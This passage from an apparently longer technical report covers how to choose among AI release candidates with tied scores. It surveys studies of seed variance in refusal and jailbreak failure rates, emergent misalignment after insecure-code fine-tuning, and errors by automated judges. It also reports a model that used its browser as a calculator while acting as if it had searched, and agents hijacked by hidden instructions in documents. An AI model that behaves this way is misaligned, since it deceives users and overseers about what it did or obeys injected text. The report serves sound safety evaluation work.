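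A higher test score sometimes even goes with worse performance elsewhere. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) took ten networks pretrained on Camelyon17 and retrained only their final layers, using ten seeds and between one and ten passes through the data. As the number of passes varied, higher accuracy on hospitals seen in training went with lower accuracy on the new hospital for nearly every network. They found similar trade-offs in four of five other datasets. The trade-off was hidden when they plotted all ten networks together and included only models trained for the same number of passes, which may be why earlier studies missed it.

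This applies directly to checkpoints, because stopping training after different numbers of passes is much like saving checkpoints from one run. In these cases, early stopping by the held-out score would pick a model that does worse elsewhere. Discarding every candidate just below the top score could also remove the one that would work best in use. A developer who can do more testing has some reason to keep candidates that score slightly lower.

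### Repeated training of language models in 2025 and 2026

Most of the models in that dispute were image classifiers. More recent studies repeat the pretraining of text-generating language models, which is closer to how chat models begin. In *PolyPythias*, Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) assembled ten pretraining runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. Average accuracy was similar across seeds, except in two runs whose training loss suddenly spiked. Yet the models' answers to two sets of science questions agreed only moderately, with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.5, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

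Some of this disagreement probably comes from guessing, because models this small don't know many of the answers. Van der Wal and colleagues also found large variation on tests of gender bias, but they attribute it to unreliable tests rather than to real differences between models. Other bias scores that vary with the seed may be unreliable for the same reason.

Larger models may vary less. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (2025) compares the probabilities that models from the same collection assign to the next word. The larger models' predictions became more alike again late in training, while the smaller models' did not. Predictions differed most on rare words and on words that carry most of a sentence's meaning.

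Two 2026 papers disagree on how much the seed matters when developers train a model briefly on artificial languages before ordinary text. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, three seeds without this stage averaged 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 across benchmarks, and adding the stage improved every seed by a similar amount. *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining* covers more natural languages and reports that, in some setups, the stage helped some otherwise identical runs and hurt others. In English, though, most of the artificial languages consistently helped its smallest models. So a stable result in one setting doesn't show that the seed is harmless in another.

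An ability can also be present in some training runs and absent in others. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) simulated repeated training by resetting the final layers of Qwen2.5, an open language model, with 80 different seeds and training it further. When multiple-choice questions made up 10% of the new data, models with 0.5 billion weights split into two groups on the MMLU knowledge test. One group scored near 0% because its models didn't answer in the required format, while the other scored at least 25%, the level of random guessing. The models with 1.5 billion weights all scored in or near the second group's range, but they split in a similar way when the data included fewer multiple-choice questions. Models from the two groups could still tie on an average over many benchmarks, though not on MMLU itself.

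*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) provides some evidence from a larger model, with 35 billion weights. It describes three fine-tunes that differed only in their seed. Two had nearly equal average scores, 76.2 and 76.4, and the other scored 68.7. One of the nearly tied runs failed to give its answer on the requested line in 10% of cases and the other in 3%. All three runs always reasoned in Greek, as the fine-tuning intended, so the seed affected some behaviours much more than others. Three runs are too few to show how typical this is.

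### What carries over to large chat models

None of these experiments compares tied release candidates of a leading chat model. Such a model has learned from far more varied text than the BERT fine-tunes and would probably not confuse who visited whom. The older failures show how a tie can hide a difference, but their size is a poor guide to how much today's candidates differ.

Greater scale does not clearly remove the problem. The BiT image classifiers in the table started from a model pretrained on 300 million images, yet their results still varied in stress tests. In the experiments of Zhao and colleagues, the larger model needed less data to learn the format reliably, but when data were scarce enough, some of its runs learned the format and others did not. A leading chat model may behave consistently on common tasks but vary on tasks that were rare in its training.

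Studies that repeat pretraining may overstate the differences between release candidates, which usually share a base model. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) reports that a new pretraining run changes how a model behaves on individual prompts. Repeated fine-tuning, as in the BERT experiments, is a closer match, but those experiments did not include the long reinforcement learning that shapes how a chat model behaves as an agent. Candidates trained with different rewards or data could differ more than these repeated runs, because the developer changed more than the seed.

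## How far safety behaviour varies between near-identical models

When researchers compare safety behaviour across near-identical models, they most often look at refusal, meaning that a model declines a harmful request. Two candidates can differ in how often they fail to refuse and in which requests they fail on.

Suppose three models answer the same four harmful prompts many times. The table gives the share of answers in which each model complies.

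| Prompt | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 20% | 40% |
| 2 | 20% | 30% | 30% |
| 3 | 30% | 40% | 20% |
| 4 | 40% | 50% | 10% |
| Average | 25% | 35% | 25% |

A and B are weakest on the same prompts, so their compliance rates have a correlation of 1, but B complies ten points more often. A and C comply equally often on average, but A is weakest where C is strongest, so their correlation is −1. The correlation helps a developer judge whether a weakness found in one candidate also exists in another. It doesn't show which candidate complies less often, because adding ten points to all of one candidate's rates leaves the correlation unchanged.

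### Which prompts a model fails on

Chang and colleagues, in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, measured both quantities in 150 models with a billion weights each. They started from 25 data recipes (pretraining datasets that differ in their sources and filtering), each with three base models pretrained with different seeds. They gave each base model the same safety training twice, using two seeds that changed only the order of the examples.

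Each model then answered each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times. A jailbreak prompt wraps a harmful request in text meant to get past a model's refusals. An automated judge marked whether each answer was a refusal, which gave each model a non-refusal rate for each prompt.

With only 20 answers per prompt, noise would keep even two identical models from correlating perfectly. The team removed this effect with a standard correction:

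corrected correlation = *r* / √(ρ₁ρ₂)

Here *r* is the measured correlation between two models, and ρ₁ and ρ₂ are their reliabilities. A model's reliability measures how closely its rates would match its own rates on a second set of 20 answers. For models built on the same base model from the main recipe, *r* averaged 0.930 and the reliabilities were around 0.945, so the corrected correlation is about 0.984.

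| What two models share | Corrected correlation, averaged over all recipes |
|---|---|
| The base model | 0.984 |
| The data recipe, but not the pretraining run | 0.811 |
| Neither the data recipe nor the pretraining run | 0.779 |

Two models built on the same base model failed on nearly the same prompts. Repeating pretraining on the same data lowered the correlation between their failures, and changing the data as well lowered it further, but by much less. This order held for all 25 recipes, and smaller models showed a similar gap between pairs that shared a base model and pairs pretrained separately on the same data.

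Pretraining again with the same seed did not reproduce the same weaknesses. Chang and colleagues pretrained one base model twice more with its original seed, and models built on these reruns and on the original correlated at only 0.844. Parallel computation on graphics chips is not exactly repeatable, and in a separate check, runs with the same seed already had different weights after the first training step. Two candidates therefore need to share the base model itself, not just its seed and dataset, to have the same weaknesses.

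When candidates share a base model, prompts that make one fail are worth trying on the others. On the 10% of prompts where one model failed most, a sibling with a different post-training seed failed 99.4% as often, and a model from another pretraining run failed 93.1% as often. Of 91 attack templates, the one that worked best on a model also worked best on its sibling in 67% of pairs, compared with 27% for models from different pretraining runs.

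Failures on individual prompts carry over less reliably. When one model failed on a prompt in at least nine answers out of ten, its sibling did the same only 75% of the time. Some of the other 25% is probably noise around the nine-in-ten cut-off, but the developer still has to run the prompt on each candidate.

### How often a model fails

The data recipe matters much more for the average rate. In Chang and colleagues' 150 models, it accounted for 49% of the variance in average non-refusal rate (95% interval 12% to 70%), the pretraining run for 32% (16% to 59%) and the post-training seed for 19% (11% to 37%). The intervals are wide, so these shares are imprecise.

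If candidates share a base model and differ only in their post-training seed, only the 19% applies to them. Other figures in the paper allow a rough conversion into percentage points. A single model's rate typically lies 3.44 points from the average for its data recipe, because of its pretraining run and post-training seed together. If the seed contributes 19 parts in 51 of that variance, its own standard deviation is

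3.44 × √(19/51) ≈ 2.1 points.

Two such candidates would then typically differ by √2 times as much, or about three points. Each model gave about 64,000 answers, so random variation adds at most 0.2 points of noise to its average, which is too little to produce that gap.

Chang and colleagues also directly measured the seed's effect on OLMo 2 1B, an open model from the research institute Ai2. They fine-tuned it once and varied the seed only in the next stage, preference training, in which the model learns from pairs of answers marked as better and worse. They also repeated post-training with the original seeds. The table gives the percentage of prompts the models refused in four of the seven prompt sets.

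| Prompt set | First seed | Repeat of first seed | Second seed | Third seed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrongREJECT, plain harmful requests | 91.2 | 90.9 | 88.3 | 89.9 |
| SORRY-Bench, plain harmful requests | 71.6 | 71.1 | 67.4 | 70.1 |
| HarmBench, jailbreak prompts | 55.6 | 54.1 | 49.9 | 50.9 |
| OR-Bench, harmless requests that sound harmful | 37.3 | 36.7 | 29.7 | 30.9 |

Across all seven sets, changing the seed moved the refusal rate by up to 7.6 points, while repeating the same seed moved it by at most 1.6. Per-prompt correlations between seeds ranged from 0.981 to 0.989. These models were therefore like A and B in the first example, with the same weak points but different overall rates.

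The model trained with the first seed refused the most jailbreak prompts, but it also refused the most harmless requests, so it isn't obvious which of the three models a developer should release. The models differed most in how often they refused harmless requests, and a developer who tested only harmful ones would have missed this.

### Separating random answers from random training

A model can refuse a prompt once and comply the next time without any change to its weights. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) gave 876 harmful prompts to four open models with 7 to 12 billion weights. Each model answered every prompt 20 times, five times at each of four temperatures. A judge model labelled each answer as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of prompts received more than one label.

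At a temperature of 1.0, five answers to the same prompt produced more than one label on 13% to 24% of prompts. Even at a temperature of zero, where the model always picks the most likely next word, 5% to 12% of prompts got more than one label. Larsen attributes this partly to small irregularities in the chips' arithmetic and partly to the judge. For one model, at least 9 of the 81 changes at that setting came from the judge alone.

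These changes affect results on single prompts more than averages, because changes in opposite directions partly cancel out. For Llama 3.1 8B at a temperature of 1.0, a single answer matched the result of repeated sampling about 90% of the time.

Researchers have to retrain a model to find the effect of the training seed. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned two small open models on ordinary questions and answers. Earlier studies had found that this kind of training can weaken refusals even when the data contain nothing harmful. The team used five seeds and saved a checkpoint after each of five passes through the data, producing 150 checkpoints across all their experiments. They scored harmfulness as the share of 440 unsafe requests that a model fulfilled.

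In the most extreme case, Llama-3.2-1B after four passes through one dataset scored 0.73 with one seed and 0.82 with another. This range appears to come from tests at a temperature of 0.7, so it includes randomness from sampling as well as from the seed. If all five models had the same true rate and their answers were independent, each score would have a standard deviation of about two percentage points, and the five scores would typically span four to five points. The observed span of nine points is about twice that, so the seeds probably produced models with different true rates. But Fraser and colleagues picked out this case because it was extreme, so the typical effect of the seed must be smaller.

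They also tested the models at temperature zero and attributed the remaining variation to the training seed. Larsen's results suggest that a little of it could still come from the chips or the judge. Fine-tuning on the human-written answers made the models substantially more harmful in every setting, so the direction of the effect was more stable than its size.

### Candidates that tie on another score

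Most of these studies do not first check that the models tie on a headline score, but *ufakzeka-1* (Teke, 2026) includes one pair that nearly does. Three versions of its 151-million-weight Turkish chat model, trained with the same recipe but different seeds, scored 75.2, 80.2 and 81.2 on helpfulness. The version that scored 80.2 failed an identity test 30 times in 200 trials, and the one that scored 81.2 failed it 59 times. If the trials were independent, that gap is about 3.5 standard errors, so it is unlikely to be chance.

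The identity test checks whether the model can still give the user's name after a long story, without confusing it with a character's. It tests memory, so failing it is not in itself a safety failure. The three versions came from a recipe that Teke tried after the released model. Teke states that the released recipe used identical data across seeds, and its three versions failed 3, 9 and 18 of 50 trials.

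The safety results in the same project were steadier. After Teke added many more phrasings to the training data, the model refused all 64 test requests about chemical, biological or incendiary agents, and did so across seeds. An earlier version's perfect score was misleading because its training data reused the test's wording. That version refused only 34 of 64 reworded requests. Two candidates may therefore both get full marks on a safety test because they have learned its wording.

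Candidates can also tie at one stage of training and differ at the next. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) made six versions of a partly trained model with a billion weights. They trained each version on a final 500 million tokens of pretraining text from a different source, adding about 1% to the text already used. One source was ordinary web text and another was text about harmful scenarios and how to respond to them. After identical fine-tuning, the six versions scored within about one point of one another on refusal, capability and following instructions.

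Then the team gave both versions the same preference training, which aimed at helpfulness and had no safety goal. Refusal fell by 32.2 points in the version last trained on web text and by 24.0 points in the version last trained on safety text. When the team instead used reinforcement learning on an arithmetic task, the two versions learned the task equally well, but refusal fell by 16.9 points in the web-text version and 6.1 points in the safety-text version.

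The versions differed in their data as well as in random choices, so this experiment does not measure the effect of a seed. The measured effect also depended on the amount of final text, falling from 9.1 points when that text was 1% of earlier training to about 0.5 points when it was roughly 0.01%. The safety version also refused more harmless requests and scored about 0.9 points lower on capability. Still, a developer who plans another round of training, or lets customers fine-tune the model, cannot assume that a tie in refusals will last.

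Lu and colleagues also repeated the later training with three seeds. The overall loss of refusal had a standard deviation across seeds of less than one point under preference training and about three points under reinforcement learning. Three seeds give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation, but the larger figure matters because developers of chat models rely heavily on reinforcement learning.

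### Broad misalignment after narrow fine-tuning

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow, flawed task, such as writing insecure code, sometimes makes it give hostile or dangerous answers to unrelated questions. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) tested how consistently it appears in 12 open models with up to 671 billion weights.

They fine-tuned each model on insecure code with two seeds and made matching versions trained on secure code. Every version completed 240 neutral sentence openings three times, and a judge model scored each completion from 0 to 10 for alignment. The table shows how far the insecure version scored below the secure one, with an asterisk marking statistically significant differences.

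| Model | First seed | Second seed |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 (671 billion weights) | 3.06* | 4.42* |
| Qwen3-235B | 1.02* | 1.21* |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.99 | 2.06* |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 1.34 | 2.29* |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 0.34 | 1.00* |

Two models became misaligned with both seeds and three with only one, while the rest showed no significant effect with either. But a significant result with only one seed does not show that the seeds differ. For DeepSeek-V3.1-Base, the significance levels imply standard errors of roughly 0.7 or more for the first seed and 0.9 or more for the second, so the 0.95-point gap between the seeds could easily be noise.

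Results for checkpoints from the same run are more directly relevant to choosing a release. Schreiber and Goldstein saved checkpoints throughout the 40 training steps and looked for the last one without significant misalignment. In the seven runs that became misaligned, this checkpoint had learned an average of 93% of the coding task. Later checkpoints gained little on the task but scored worse on alignment. Using task score to decide when to stop training would often have meant training past the safer checkpoint.

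The last aligned checkpoint also depended on the seed. For Qwen3-235B it came at step 24 in one run and step 12 in the other, so stopping at step 24 would have been safe in one run but too late in the other. These steps are approximate, because a checkpoint counted as aligned whenever the test found no significant difference, and a larger test might have found misalignment earlier. Early stopping worked less well for models trained on reckless medical advice, which became misaligned before they had learned most of the task.

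In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found less variation between runs. They fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice, using several learning-rate schedules, and looked for pairs of runs in which one had learned the task better and was also better aligned on other questions. The largest such difference shrank steadily as they added test questions and answers, which suggests that the apparent winners in small tests were mostly due to chance. The result does not rule out seed effects, because they varied the schedule and not the seed. It is still a good reason to doubt small differences measured on a few dozen questions.

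Misalignment rates are particularly noisy because a few questions may produce most of the bad answers. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports a rate of 27.7% over 2,100 answers from three seeds, with a 95% interval from 21.3% to 34.6%. If the answers had been independent, the interval would have extended less than two points on either side of the rate. The rate ranged from zero on some questions to nearly half on others. For this behaviour, adding new questions therefore reduces the noise more than collecting extra answers to the same ones.

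### Errors by automated judges

All of these studies used automated judges for at least some of their results, and the judges make mistakes. Chang and colleagues had two people label a sample of their 150 models' answers to jailbreak prompts. The judge counted 55% of the answers as non-refusals, while the people counted 30%. Only about half of the answers the judge flagged were real non-refusals, although it missed very few.

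If the judge makes the same mistakes on every candidate, it exaggerates the rates and the gaps between them but still ranks the candidates correctly. A measured gap of three points might really be one and a half. But if the judge misclassifies one candidate's refusals more often because of their style, it can create a gap where there is none. Chang and colleagues found no sign that the judge's accuracy depended on the data recipe, but they had only about 16 labelled answers per recipe, too few to rule it out.

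The finding about which prompts fail held up better. When people labelled a separate set of 1,200 answers from four models, models with the same base model again agreed more closely than models from different pretraining runs.

A developer can correct much of the error in the rates with little effort. Because this judge missed few real failures, people could check a random sample of the answers it flagged for each candidate and largely ignore those it didn't flag. They could also record how harmful each flagged answer is, since two candidates with the same rate could still cause different amounts of harm. In one example from Fraser and colleagues, the judge counted an essentially harmless reply as fulfilling an unsafe request.

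### Why the studies differ

The studies seem to disagree about how much the seed matters. *ufakzeka-1* reports that seeds changed the results as much as all the recipes Teke tried. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, which covers much larger models, reports that the seed outweighed every change to the data or recipe it tested. It estimates that detecting even the largest of those effects, 6.3 points, would take about 11 seeds per version. By contrast, *DACE* (2026), which presents a safety training method, reports that its main safety gains over a rival method were ten to a hundred times larger than the spread between three seeds.

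Much of this disagreement arises because the studies compared changing the seed with different kinds of changes. A training method aimed directly at refusals can change them far more than a new seed does, while a small adjustment to the data may not. Even in *DACE*, the differences between the two methods in following instructions and answering harmless requests were no larger than the variation between seeds.

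How much safety behaviour varies also seems to depend on the type of request. Results were steadiest for plain harmful requests, which safety training covers most directly. In Chang and colleagues' main data recipe, models from different pretraining runs correlated at 0.89 on plain harmful requests and 0.81 on jailbreak prompts. Larsen's models consistently refused requests about self-harm but often gave mixed answers to requests for copyrighted text. This fits the idea of underspecification, since training settles the clear cases and leaves more to chance in borderline ones, though the studies did not set out to test that explanation.

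Chang and colleagues' models have at most a billion parameters and were post-trained without reinforcement learning, so a leading chat model might refuse more consistently. But in Schreiber and Goldstein's experiments, the largest models were the most prone to emergent misalignment.

The available evidence suggests that candidates with the same base model and safety training share most of their weaknesses but may differ by a few percentage points in how often they fail. A developer can therefore pool the prompts that testers find across all candidates, but has to measure each candidate's failure rate separately. That test should include many borderline and harmless requests, because candidates that all refuse the most obviously harmful requests may still differ on these.

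## Scoring candidates by scenario and choosing by expected loss

A decision table collects the developer's measurements of the candidates. Each row is a candidate, each column is a scenario, and each cell gives that candidate's loss in that scenario.

### Listing the scenarios

Each session should belong to exactly one scenario, so that the scenarios' shares of use add up to 100%. Usage logs show which scenarios are common. Past incidents and testers' reports reveal rarer ones that a sample of those logs might miss, such as an agent opening a web page that contains hidden instructions.

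A developer that already has a model in use can also replay real conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this. OpenAI takes a random sample of recent conversations, with identifying details removed, and cuts each one off after a user's message. The candidate writes the next reply, and an automated grader checks it for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The share of replies that show each kind is the forecast of its rate after release.

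Where the real rate of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between releases, replay predicted the direction of the change in 92% of cases, compared with 54% for a set of difficult prompts that had caused misbehaviour before. But for GPT-5.4, replay did no better overall than assuming that the model would misbehave as often as its predecessor, partly because many of the rates barely changed. Tied checkpoints probably differ less than successive releases, so replay may be less reliable for ranking them.

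Outside researchers and new developers have no such records. Williams and colleagues also tried replaying WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, and the results correctly predicted which of two models would do better in about 64% of comparisons.

Any list of scenarios will omit some failures. A classic way to estimate the chance that the next session shows a new type of failure is to divide the number of types seen exactly once by the number of sessions. If 2,000 sessions produced six types of failure that each occurred once, the estimate is 6/2,000, or 0.3%. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) develops an upper bound on this chance that remains valid even if the developer checks it after every session and stops testing once it is low enough. The bound covers only how likely a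 new failure is, and a rare failure could still be very harmful.

### Finding tests that separate the candidates

Many test questions reveal nothing about which candidate is better, because every candidate passes them or every candidate fails. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, measured this for eight safety benchmarks and 192 models, using a method from educational testing. The information that a question provides about a model is

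*a*²*P*(1 − *P*)

Here *P* is the model's chance of passing, and *a* is how sharply that chance rises with the model's overall ability. For the same *a*, a question the model passes half the time is about 25 times as informative as one it passes 99% of the time. This is another reason to include borderline requests.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found 41 pairs of models that a 40-question test of ability could not distinguish on any benchmark. More than half were different snapshots or sizes of one company's models. Yet the two models in the typical pair got different results on 1,052 of about 5,000 questions. Some of these differences are probably noise, because each model answered each question only once.

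Other methods search for the kinds of prompt on which two models differ. *PromptSplit* (Lotfian, Jalali and Farnia, 2026) compares numerical representations of the prompts and outputs. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) uses a language model to read about 20 pairs of responses and propose, in words, a difference between the two models. The researchers then test the proposed difference on prompts they had set aside. This test is necessary because a search through enough responses will turn up some differences that are due to chance.

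Prompts chosen because the candidates perform differently on them give a poor estimate of how often failures will occur in use. A developer can use these prompts to learn which scenarios need careful measurement, then measure the loss on a random sample of sessions from each. If all candidates do equally badly in a scenario, it adds the same amount to each candidate's expected loss and doesn't affect which candidate has the lowest.

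### Testing under the conditions of use

Users often reach a model through a scaffold, software that gives the model tools, splits up its tasks or has it review its own answers. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) gave six models from different companies the same safety questions directly and through three scaffolds. Two changed the average safety score by less than one percentage point. The third, map-reduce, splits a question into parts, has the model answer each part separately, and combines the answers. It lowered the average score by 7.3 points.

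The average hid large differences between models. On a benchmark of how often a model resists agreeing with a user's stated opinion, Claude Opus 4.6 resisted in 49.0% of cases and Llama 4 in 11.0% when asked directly. Under a map-reduce scaffold, Claude Opus 4.6 fell by 16.8 points and Llama 4 rose by 18.8, which left them about two points apart. A buyer who planned to use that scaffold would have learned little from the direct test.

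Map-reduce may cause much of its harm by changing the questions. Most were multiple choice, and the scaffold usually dropped the answer options when it split them up. In a separate experiment with five models, Gringras found that the same questions about social bias got 94.3% safe answers as multiple choice and 99.2% as open questions. *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, Gringras's earlier post on the forum LessWrong, reported a much larger gap, from 83.0% to 99.2%. The two formats used different scoring methods, so the gap may not reflect a real change in behaviour.

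Gringras also estimated how reliably an average over the four benchmarks would rank models. On a scale from 0 to 1, the estimate was 0.251, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.879, which is too uncertain to base a release on. Candidates that share a base model would probably respond to a scaffold more similarly than these six models did, but a developer can avoid relying on that assumption by testing agent tasks in the scaffold that customers will use.

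Small mismatches between tests and real use can also cause large prediction errors. GPT-5.4 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They attribute most of the error to differences between the test environment and the live product.

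### Putting losses on one scale

The developer needs to know how bad the failures are as well as how often they happen. *ERRORQUAKE* (Wang, 2026) scored the severity of factual errors by 21 open models from 0 to 4. DeepSeek-V3.2 and Ministral-14B both made errors on 58.6% of questions. But in the curves fitted to the more serious errors, errors became about 4.5 times rarer with each extra point of severity for DeepSeek-V3.2, and about 13 times rarer for Ministral-14B. DeepSeek-V3.2's serious errors therefore extended further towards outright fabrication. The models' rankings changed considerably when Wang used a coarser severity scale, so the paper gives stronger evidence that equal error rates can hide different severity than it does about any one model.

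To combine frequency and severity, the developer can multiply the probability of each type of failure by the harm it causes and add up the results:

L = Σ *p*ₖ*h*ₖ

Here *p*ₖ is the probability of failure type *k* in a session, and *h*ₖ is the harm from one such failure. The table used from here on contains invented data for three candidates, A, B and C, with tied headline scores. One unit of loss is the harm from a minor failure, such as a user losing an hour's work, and the figures are losses per 10,000 sessions of each kind.

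| Candidate | Ordinary chat (90% of use) | Agent tasks with untrusted documents (8%) | Deliberate misuse (2%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 30 | 60 |
| B | 6 | 20 | 50 |
| C | 3 | 12 | 56 |

An untrusted document is one that someone other than the user or developer may have written, and it may contain instructions meant to hijack the agent. Checkpoint A does best in ordinary chat, C on agent tasks, and B under misuse.

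These numbers depend on how the developer weighs different harms. Suppose A's loss of 30 on agent tasks comes from ten minor failures, counted as one unit each, and two severe ones, such as leaked passwords, counted as ten units each, while B's loss of 20 comes from twenty minor failures. If the developer counted a severe failure as only three units, A's loss would fall to 16, below B's.

Published scales differ in how much more weight they give to severe harms. *Almost Human, Except When It Matters* (2026), a test of voice assistants, gives threats to life a weight of 10, financial loss 5 and poor service 1. *HALF* (2025), a fairness test, gives its most serious areas of use only three times the weight of its mildest. Other scales only rank harms. *Safe for Whom?* (2025), for example, ranks them from 1 (negligible) to 7 (which includes death). Using those ranks as losses would treat a death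 as no worse than seven negligible harms.

Testing cannot determine how many leaked passwords are as bad as one serious injury. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) similarly argues that weighing the risks of different mistaken conclusions from benchmarks inevitably involves value judgements. The worst-case and minimax-regret rules depend on the same judgement as the expected-loss rule because they use the same losses. Multiplying every loss by the same number does not change which candidate any of the three rules chooses, but changing the ratio between a severe and a minor harm can change all three choices. A developer should therefore set the ratios before seeing the results, so that nobody can adjust them to favour a particular candidate.

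### How many trials rare failures need

Suppose a candidate completes 300 agent sessions without a severe failure. If its true failure rate were *p*, the chance of this would be (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰, which is 5% when *p* is about 1%. The upper 95% bound on the failure rate is therefore about 1%. The rule of three gives a shortcut for this calculation, since the bound is roughly 3/*n* after *n* trials with no failures.

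A 1% rate would mean 100 severe failures in 10,000 sessions. At ten units each, the loss would be 1,000, much more than any figure in the table. So 300 clean sessions are far too few to establish losses this low.

Comparing two candidates takes more trials. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between failure rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ at the usual 5% level, the number needed for each candidate is approximately

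*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

For failure rates of 0.1% and 0.5%, the formula gives about 2,900 trials per candidate. One candidate would fail about three times and the other about 15. The formula is only approximate with so few failures.

By the same formula, measuring the differences in the table would take many sessions. If every failure counted as one unit, it would take about 10,000 agent sessions per candidate to distinguish A's loss of 30 from C's loss of 12. In ordinary chat, which accounts for the most use, distinguishing their losses of 1 and 3 would take about 78,000 sessions each.

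Some sampling methods can reduce the number of samples needed to estimate a rare failure rate. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, repeatedly check partly written answers and take more samples from those that seem to be heading towards a failure. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) instead samples from a deliberately unsafe version of the model and reweights the results to estimate the original's failure rate. Both methods look for rare answers to prompts the developer already has, so they help less when the prompt itself is rare. The problem of demonstrating a very low failure rate is older than language models. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) cites work from 1993 by Littlewood and Strigini on how many trials this takes.

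The developer must also decide what failure rate to enter in the table for a candidate that has not failed. Zero is too optimistic, but the upper bound can also be misleading. If A had 300 sessions without a failure and C had 3,000, their upper bounds would be 1% and 0.1%, and A would look ten times worse only because the developer had tested it less. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) recommends combining the trials with earlier knowledge and using the resulting average estimate in the decision.

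Suppose the developer's earlier knowledge is roughly equivalent to having seen one failure in 1,000 sessions of a similar model. After 300 clean sessions, the estimated failure rate is 1/1,300, or about 0.08%. If the developer had instead started with no view and treated every failure rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely, the estimate would be 1/302, or about 0.33%. When the data contain no failures, the estimate depends heavily on the starting assumption. Winkler and colleagues therefore argue for choosing that assumption carefully, because a supposedly neutral one may be quite unrealistic.

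### Applying the expected-loss rule

As a formula, the expected loss of a candidate *c* is

E(*c*) = Σ P(*s*) × L(*c*, *s*)

Here P(*s*) is the share of use in scenario *s*, and L(*c*, *s*) is candidate *c*'s loss in that scenario. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* defines expected utility the same way, but with a measure of how good the outcomes are instead of how bad.

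| Candidate | From chat | From agent tasks | From misuse | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 2.40 | 1.20 | 4.50 |
| B | 5.40 | 1.60 | 1.00 | 8.00 |
| C | 2.70 | 0.96 | 1.12 | 4.78 |

The rule selects A because it has the lowest expected loss. A has the highest loss of the three on agent tasks and under misuse, but its slightly lower loss than C in chats outweighs this because chats make up 90% of use. Dividing the scenarios differently, such as by splitting agent tasks into two groups, each with its own share and loss, would not change the expected losses.

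A leads C by only 0.28, and that lead depends on the scenario weights. Suppose misuse stays at 2% of use while agent tasks replace some ordinary chat.

| Agent tasks as a share of use | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 3.34 | 7.44 | 4.42 |
| 8% | 4.50 | 8.00 | 4.78 |
| 12% | 5.66 | 8.56 | 5.14 |
| 20% | 7.98 | 9.68 | 5.86 |

If *q* is the share of agent tasks, A's expected loss is 2.18 + 29*q* and C's is 4.06 + 9*q*, so C has a lower expected loss than A once agent tasks exceed 9.4% of use. B would have the lowest expected loss only if misuse made up more than a third of use.

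Small errors in the losses can also change the choice. At the original weights, C would win if A's true loss on agent tasks were above 33.5 rather than 30, or if the developer decided that harms from agent tasks and misuse were about 20% worse, relative to harms in ordinary chat, than first assumed.

### The case for expected loss

The Stanford Encyclopedia entry describes two main kinds of argument for expected utility. One is based on consistency and uses representation theorems, which prove that a person whose preferences satisfy certain conditions chooses as if maximising expected utility for some set of utilities. Defenders then argue that violating these conditions is irrational.

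One condition of expected utility theory is that preferences must not run in a circle. Suppose a developer prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Starting with C, it would pay a little to switch to B, then to A, then back to C, ending up with the same candidate and less money. *Money-Pump Arguments* examines whether arguments of this kind can establish all the theory's conditions.

*There are no coherence theorems*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, replies that no theorem shows that people must maximise expected utility to avoid such losses. Someone might have no preference between two options without regarding them as equally good, which violates the theory's usual requirement of a complete ranking. But they can still avoid these losses, for example by never accepting an option worse than one they have already turned down.

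Even if the consistency argument is sound, it does little to settle this choice, because it requires only that a developer's losses and probabilities be consistent, without specifying what they should be. Choosing B would be consistent for a developer who expected misuse to make up half of all use, even if that expectation were unrealistic.

The other argument is about the long run. *On expected utility, part 1* compares saving one life for certain with a 1% chance of saving 1,000. Someone who takes the gamble once will probably save nobody, but someone who takes it a great many times, with independent chances, will almost certainly save about ten times as many lives as someone who always chooses the certain option.

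Expected loss is still a reasonable criterion for a one-time release because the model may then handle millions of sessions. Over ten million sessions with the shares in the table, A would cause a loss of about 4,500 units and C about 4,780. Random variation between sessions would mostly average out if the harms were moderate and independent, but an error in the scenario weights would not, because it affects every session. If agent tasks made up 12% of use, A would do worse than C, and the difference would grow with the number of sessions.

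### Uncertain weights and irreversible harm

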